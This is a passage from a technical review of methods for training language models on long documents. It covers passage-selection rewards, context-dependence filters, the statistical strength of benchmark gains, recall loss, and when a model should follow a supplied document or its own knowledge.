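Here $p_j$ is the probability that the model selects the passage, and $\delta_j$ is the most the passage can add to the expected reward. $E_j$ is the event that the model has also selected the other passages that make this one useful. Suppose a question needs four passages and the model selects each independently with a probability of 0.2. The chance that it selects the other three is $0.2^3$, or 0.8 per cent, so it almost never gets credit for selecting the fourth.

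The formula also explains the problem with the one-paragraph sample. If a student can earn the full reward from chapter 2, reading the appendix adds no reward, so $\delta_j$ is zero and training doesn't teach the student to read it.

Chen and colleagues therefore have the model list the relevant passages before it answers, and they add an extra reward for a good list. This reward gives more weight to finding the right passages than to leaving out wrong ones, but it still penalises a model that lists everything. The model gets only a tenth of the extra reward if its answer earns nothing. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-14B-1M on three long-context benchmarks.

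| Benchmark | Before training | Answer reward only | Answer and passage rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| RULER-QA | 75.20 | 73.17 | 88.90 |
| LongBench v2 | 40.2 | 39.8 | 46.5 |
| LongReason | 73.55 | 72.33 | 78.42 |

Training with the answer reward alone left the model slightly worse on all three than it was before training. Two smaller models also did better with both rewards than with the answer reward alone. Rewarding only the list didn't work either, since the 7-billion-parameter model's score on LongBench v2 improved quickly and then declined.

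This is good evidence that rewarding the choice of passages helps, but a correct list of passages doesn't prove that the answer came from them. The model could pick passages that match the question's subject and then answer from memory. Chen and colleagues don't describe a closed-book test, and one of their sample questions is about *The Last American*, a novel from 1889 that the model may have seen in training. The passage labels are uncertain too. One model wrote the questions, marked the necessary passages and graded the results, and the paper doesn't describe removing a passage to check whether the answer changes.

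Supervised fine-tuning has a similar problem if the teacher's reasoning contains steps that the document doesn't support. A check on the final answer can miss such steps, and the student then trains on them. *LongForge* (2026) measured the share of supported steps in samples from seven existing long-context training sets. The average ranged from 90.5 per cent in LongAlign to 57.2 per cent in LongAlpaca, where 39 per cent of the samples had more than half of their steps unsupported.

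A developer can also train the student to notice missing evidence. *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (2026) builds four versions of each context: one with no real support, one that lacks a necessary fact, one with just enough evidence and one with extra text. In one form of the training, the model must refuse on the first two and answer on the others. A model that stops at the first relevant paragraph would often answer when it should refuse.

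### The cost of finer tests

The best argument for removing the whole document is that finer tests take far more computation. If the pump manual has 20 sections of 1,500 tokens each, deleting them one at a time requires processing 20 inputs of 28,500 tokens, or 570,000 tokens for one question. For a dataset the size of AllSpark's, that would be about 5.5 billion tokens. Software that reuses its processing of the text before each cut would reduce this. Testing every combination of sections would take more than a million runs per question.

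Finer tests also need more checking. After removing evidence, *Stop When Memory Suffices* (2026) has several models try the question and discards the altered context if any of them succeeds, because the remaining text may still support the answer. UTILMEM needs three answers and four comparisons for each candidate question. Its judges have to decide which of two long answers is worse, which is harder than checking whether an answer contains 7302. Judges can disagree a lot on questions like this. Of the 53 puzzles with a targeted deletion, Gemini called 34 unsolvable, Claude 28 and GPT-5.4 23.

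These are good reasons to start with whole-document removal, but a developer can still catch the one-paragraph sample with fairly little compute by testing each section alone. Twenty inputs of 1,500 tokens are as long in total as the manual, although the model has to write 20 answers and a judge has to grade them. *Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) applies a similar filter to examples from LongRLVR's data that have two to five marked passages, and discards an example if one passage alone provides most of the value of the full set.

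## Does filtering produce better models, and at what cost?

Every check described so far uses computation or discards data, so a developer needs to know whether the trained model is better. Goyal and colleagues' perplexity filter kept a model relying on context, but they measured this mainly with passages that contradicted its memory. *Learning to Learn from Context* has a more direct test on difficult reading tasks. The AllSpark team trained one student model on samples that had passed its gap check and another on samples from before the check.

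### What the whole dataset achieves

For its main experiments, the team used the full dataset. It trained the same student on identical questions with answers from three different teachers, then trained two of the resulting models further with reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of CL-bench tasks each model solved.

| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Student after fine-tuning | Student after reinforcement learning |
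|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13.7 (untrained) | 16.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 20.9 | 19.8 | 24.5 |
| Kimi-K3 | 27.0 | 19.7 | Not reported |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 23.9 | 22.8 | 24.6 |

The best student slightly outscored its teacher, which has nearly 70 times as many parameters. On CL-bench Life, the follow-up with everyday material, the student's score rose from 8.4 to 13.8 per cent.

The strongest teacher, Kimi-K3, produced the weakest student. The AllSpark team thinks the student copied Kimi-K3's brevity without its skill. In one task, the model plays a grumpy neighbour who must brush off personal questions, and the user asks whether he has a spare screw at his house. Kimi-K3's student reasoned for 155 tokens and missed the rule about personal questions, while Qwen3.8's student reasoned for 408 tokens and applied it.

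Some of the 9.1-point gain from fine-tuning on Qwen3.8's answers would probably have come from imitating a stronger model on any subject. The same training raised the student's score on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles with no document to read, from 47.4 to 63.8 per cent. Measuring this effect would require training the student on Qwen3.8's answers to ordinary questions and then testing it on CL-bench, but the team reports no such run. Better instruction-following can't be the whole explanation, though, because with GLM-5.2 as the teacher, the student gained 6.1 points on CL-bench while its score on AdvancedIF, a test of instruction-following, fell from 59.6 to 50.6.

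Reinforcement learning raised the best fine-tuned student's score by 1.8 points, but the median answer grew from 1,492 to 2,569 tokens. The model also failed more of the rubrics against making things up, and its ARC-AGI-1 score dropped back to 51.8. When the team penalised long reasoning, the CL-bench score fell to 20.9, lower than before reinforcement learning.

### What the gap check adds

To measure the effect of the check, the AllSpark team trained two student models on 3,000 samples each, with GLM-5.2 as the teacher. The student trained on checked samples solved 19.17 per cent of CL-bench, and the one trained on unchecked samples solved 17.75 per cent. The untrained model solved 13.7 per cent, so training on unchecked samples raised the score by about 4 points, and most of the improvement didn't depend on the check.

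Both sets used rewritten documents, so the result measures what the check adds after rewriting, when fewer memorised answers are left to catch. The check might add much more with original documents. The team reports no training run without rewriting and compared original and rewritten documents only by the teacher's reasoning, so rewriting's effect on the student's score is unknown.

The test also can't show which of the check's conditions helped. A third of the samples failed at first, but the team doesn't report which conditions they failed. If the teacher answered most of those samples badly even with the document, the gain came mainly from ordinary quality control.

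The team concludes that training on samples that don't need the document can hurt the model, but these samples may merely have been useless. If the student learned nothing from a third of the unchecked set, it effectively had about 2,000 samples instead of 3,000. In the team's scaling experiment with Qwen3.8 as the teacher, the score rose from 20.2 per cent with 1,000 samples to 22.8 with 9,625, or about 2.6 points for a tenfold increase. At that rate, losing 1,000 of 3,000 samples would lower the score by roughly half a point. That would leave about one point for actual harm, if the whole difference is real.

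A third run on 2,000 checked samples would separate the two explanations. It would also answer a more practical question, because a developer with a fixed pool of samples has to choose between training on all of them and training on the two-thirds that pass. (AllSpark's retry partly avoids this choice.)

### How certain is a difference of 1.42 points?

CL-bench has 1,899 tasks, so the two students solved 364 and 337 of them, a difference of 27. Suppose that every task is an independent trial and that the two students' results are unrelated. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is then

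$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1917\times 0.8083+0.1775\times 0.8225}{1899}}\approx 0.0126$$

or 1.26 percentage points. The observed difference is 1.42/1.26, or about 1.1 standard errors. If the check had no effect, a difference at least this large in either direction would still occur about a quarter of the time. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −1.0 to +3.9 points. By the same calculation, the 9.1-point gain from fine-tuning is more than seven standard errors, and the 1.8-point gain from reinforcement learning is 1.3.

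Both assumptions are wrong. The students answered the same tasks and probably solved many of the same easy ones. A paired comparison accounts for this by counting only the tasks that exactly one student solved. If there are $d$ of these, the difference is about $27/\sqrt{d}$ standard errors.

| Tasks that exactly one student solved | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 572 (expected if the results are unrelated) | 1.1 |
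| 300 | 1.6 |
| 190 | 2.0 |

The gap between the students' scores would reach the conventional threshold of about two standard errors only if they differed on at most about 190 tasks. They would then have solved about 255 tasks in common. The team doesn't report how many tasks they differed on, although it could count them from the answers it has already graded.

Shared contexts probably make the result less certain. The tasks come from 500 contexts, and a model that misreads one may fail several tasks at once. There are nearly four tasks per context, so if their results had a correlation of 0.2, the standard error would grow by about a quarter and the unpaired difference would be only 0.9 standard errors. In a paired comparison, shared contexts matter only if one student's advantage over the other is concentrated in certain contexts.

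Neither adjustment accounts for the randomness of training. The team describes only one student for each set, and a different random selection of 3,000 samples would have produced a somewhat different student. If such changes typically moved each score by one point, the difference between two students would typically move by about 1.4 points ($\sqrt{2}$), as much as the measured effect. Repeating the experiment with several random selections would show how much the scores vary.

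The gap check probably helps a little, since the result is in the same direction as that of Goyal and colleagues' filtering experiment, but this test alone is weak evidence. Later training might also erase the advantage. The students of GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8 were 3.0 points apart on CL-bench after fine-tuning, but 0.1 apart after reinforcement learning.

### Larger gains on fictional documents

The AllSpark team built its training data from public documents, so it checked whether the gains were limited to similar material. Based on its rough audit of CL-bench's sources, it found that they were not.

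| Source of the context | Tasks | Untrained | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional or unclear | 1,063 | 17.5% | 31.1% | 32.9% |
| Public | 836 | 9.0% | 12.2% | 14.1% |

About 84 per cent of the net increase in solved tasks after fine-tuning came from tasks with fictional contexts. This is evidence against the idea that the student had memorised public documents that also appear in the benchmark, because memorisation should have helped most on the public tasks. The team concludes that the student learned a general way of reasoning that transfers to fictional contexts, which is plausible, but other explanations also fit the result.

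The team acknowledges that the public tasks may be harder and that all-or-nothing scoring hides progress on hard tasks, but this probably explains only part of the gap. If each task behaved like five independent rubrics, an assumption that roughly matched the other models' results on CL-bench, the student's pass rate per rubric would have risen from 71 to 79 per cent on fictional contexts and from 62 to 66 per cent on public ones. The improvement on fictional contexts would still have been about twice as large.

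The fictional contexts may also be more like the training data, because rewritten documents and invented legal systems both contain names and numbers that match nothing in the student's memory. This pattern would appear if the student had learned to use unfamiliar documents but still answered from memory when it recognised one. That would be a weakness, because people often ask models about public documents. A developer could test for it by rewriting CL-bench's public contexts and checking whether the student's gain increases.

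Alternatively, the student may lack background knowledge. An invented rulebook has to include the information needed to understand it, whereas a technical paper often assumes knowledge that a fairly small model lacks and that practice at reading would not supply.

### The cost in recall

Fine-tuning lowered the student's score on SimpleQA's factual questions from 20.9 to 18.7 per cent, a net loss of about a tenth of its correct answers. Its scores on other knowledge tests rose or fell by a point or less. After reinforcement learning, the SimpleQA score recovered to 20.4, so the student had probably kept most of the facts during fine-tuning but become worse at producing them. The team doesn't report a SimpleQA score for the student trained on unchecked samples, so the loss may come from fine-tuning in general rather than from the gap check.

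Other studies have measured this drawback more carefully. They didn't test closed-book filters, but these filters change the data in a similar way because they remove the questions that reward recall.

In the comparison by Lee and colleagues, models trained with passages averaged 5.5 points higher than the others across 11 datasets when test questions came with passages, but scored lower when they didn't. An earlier paper from the same group, *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* (2025), describes this drop as gradual forgetting of prior knowledge, but its main results are the same, so it isn't independent confirmation.

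The experiment with false answers is more reassuring. Models trained on false answers with supporting passages memorised less of the false information and kept more of the true information than models trained on the same answers without passages. A student that sees the altered port number in a specification is therefore less likely to learn that HTTPS really uses port 6128 than one that sees only the question and answer.

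This protection probably depends on training the model to predict only the answer. When Lee and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to predict the passage as well as the answer, its accuracy on passages that contradicted its memory fell from 72.3 to 47.0 per cent. Training on the passage too could easily lower accuracy by more than a gap check raises it.

*Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* fine-tunes five Qwen3 models on multiple-choice questions in law, health, economics and psychology, varying how useful the context is. Each question comes with eight one-sentence documents, of which none, four or all eight are relevant. At test time, the documents support the right answer, support a wrong one, or are missing. The table gives the average accuracy of the largest model, which has 14 billion parameters.

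| Documents at test time | Before fine-tuning | Trained with none relevant | Trained with four relevant | Trained with eight relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support the right answer | 85.4 | 86.3 | 89.8 | 89.8 |
| Support a wrong answer | 36.9 | 43.0 | 30.2 | 28.5 |
| Missing | 63.5 | 64.7 | 62.3 | 58.4 |

Across the five models, training with eight relevant documents instead of none lowered accuracy on tests without documents by 1.7 to 6.3 points, though the smallest drop was not statistically significant. Leaving out the documents at test time also changed the prompt format, so the researchers repeated the test with eight irrelevant documents in their place. The 14-billion-parameter model still scored lower after training with relevant documents (58.2) than after training with irrelevant ones (65.7).

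With four relevant documents, this model got the full benefit with a smaller drawback, so making every context as informative as possible may be a mistake. However, the setting is harsh because the relevant documents always supported the right answer during training, which did little to teach the models to do anything but follow them.

While developing *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, Yandex found that training only on questions about supplied documents had made the model rely too heavily on such documents. Adding irrelevant documents to a factual question cut accuracy by a relative 30 to 40 per cent. For example, a model that scored 70 per cent without documents would have scored 42 to 49 per cent with them. Yandex then added training questions paired with irrelevant documents, and the drop shrank to 10 per cent.

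Scores on standard long-context benchmarks had risen after the synthetic data was added, so they did not reveal the problem. Yandex's test may exaggerate the problem, since each prompt starts with four solved examples whose documents do contain the answers. This makes the model more likely to look for the next answer in the documents too.

### Should a model follow the document or judge it?

Researchers disagree about whether training should teach a model to follow a passage that contradicts its memory. Goyal and colleagues count this as a success, while *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* treats much the same behaviour as a failure, because the misleading documents it uses support wrong answers.

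Following the document makes most sense when the user wants to know what it says, as when a lawyer asks about a contract, or when the model's memory may be out of date. *Knowledgeless Language Models* takes this approach furthest by pretraining models on text with the names anonymised, so that they memorise fewer facts. These models recalled far less than standard models in closed-book tests but often did better when the context contained the information. When the retrieved evidence was imperfect, their scores were up to 20 to 25 per cent higher in relative terms.

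*Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (Sun, Chow and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model should trust context selectively. It also warns against ignoring context altogether, since a model that does so looks robust to misleading text but can't benefit from correct text.

*HealthContradict* (2025), a study of medical questions, measures the two failures separately. Over-reliance on memory is the share of a model's wrong answers that stay wrong after it receives a correct document. Vulnerability to misleading context is the share of its right answers that become wrong after it receives an incorrect one. For example, a model might answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly without documents. If correct documents fix 30 of its 40 wrong answers and incorrect documents make 30 of its 60 right answers wrong, its over-reliance is 25 per cent and its vulnerability is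 50 per cent. A model that always followed the document would have an over-reliance of 0 per cent and a vulnerability of 100 per cent.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites earlier work in which a model should follow the document when the task is about the document, but resist it when the task calls for the model's own knowledge. This distinction resolves much of the disagreement. If a user supplies the altered specification and asks which port it gives, the model should answer 6128. If the user asks which port a secure web server normally uses, it should answer 443, preferably with a warning that the specification gives a different port.

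### The mixture of samples for each goal

The two goals require different answers to some of the same training samples.

| Training sample | Target if the model should always follow | Target if the model should judge |
|---|---|---|
| Altered document, question about what it says | The document's answer | The document's answer |
| Misleading document, question about the world | The document's answer | The true answer |
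| Irrelevant documents, factual question | "The documents do not say" | The answer from memory, if the model has it |
| No document, factual question | The answer from memory | The answer from memory |

If a model should always follow the document, most of its training samples should be context-dependent, so closed-book filters and rewritten documents suit this goal. The developer still needs some questions that the document doesn't answer, or the model may learn to extract an answer from any text it receives.

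Including questions without passages in training helps preserve recall. When Lee and colleagues varied the mixture, about half with passages and half without gave the best balance. Using two separate models, chosen by whether the question came with a passage, worked slightly better, averaging 56.7 against 55.6 for the mixed model. But they assumed the passages were reliable and relevant. If a passage were irrelevant, their rule would select the model more likely to be misled by it.

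To learn when to trust a document, a model needs to see both reliable and unreliable ones. Sun and colleagues presented each question in four forms: with no added context, or with misleading, correct or irrelevant context. They looked for questions that the model answered correctly without context but wrongly with misleading context, then applied direct preference optimisation to pairs of answers drawn equally from all four forms. After this training, misleading context turned substantially fewer correct answers into wrong ones, and accuracy held up in the other three conditions.

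This method starts with questions that the model can already answer, which are the ones a closed-book filter discards. If a model has learned nothing about a subject, it has no memory to compare with the document, so a strictly filtered dataset provides little training in weighing memory against documents. A developer who wants a model that can do this should therefore keep the discarded questions and write misleading documents for them.

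The student also needs a way to tell the cases apart. If training rewards 6128 in one sample and 443 in another after the same altered specification and the same question, the student can only learn to guess. Wording such as "according to this specification" makes the difference clear. A document's date or source can also do so, if these details actually indicate which documents are reliable.
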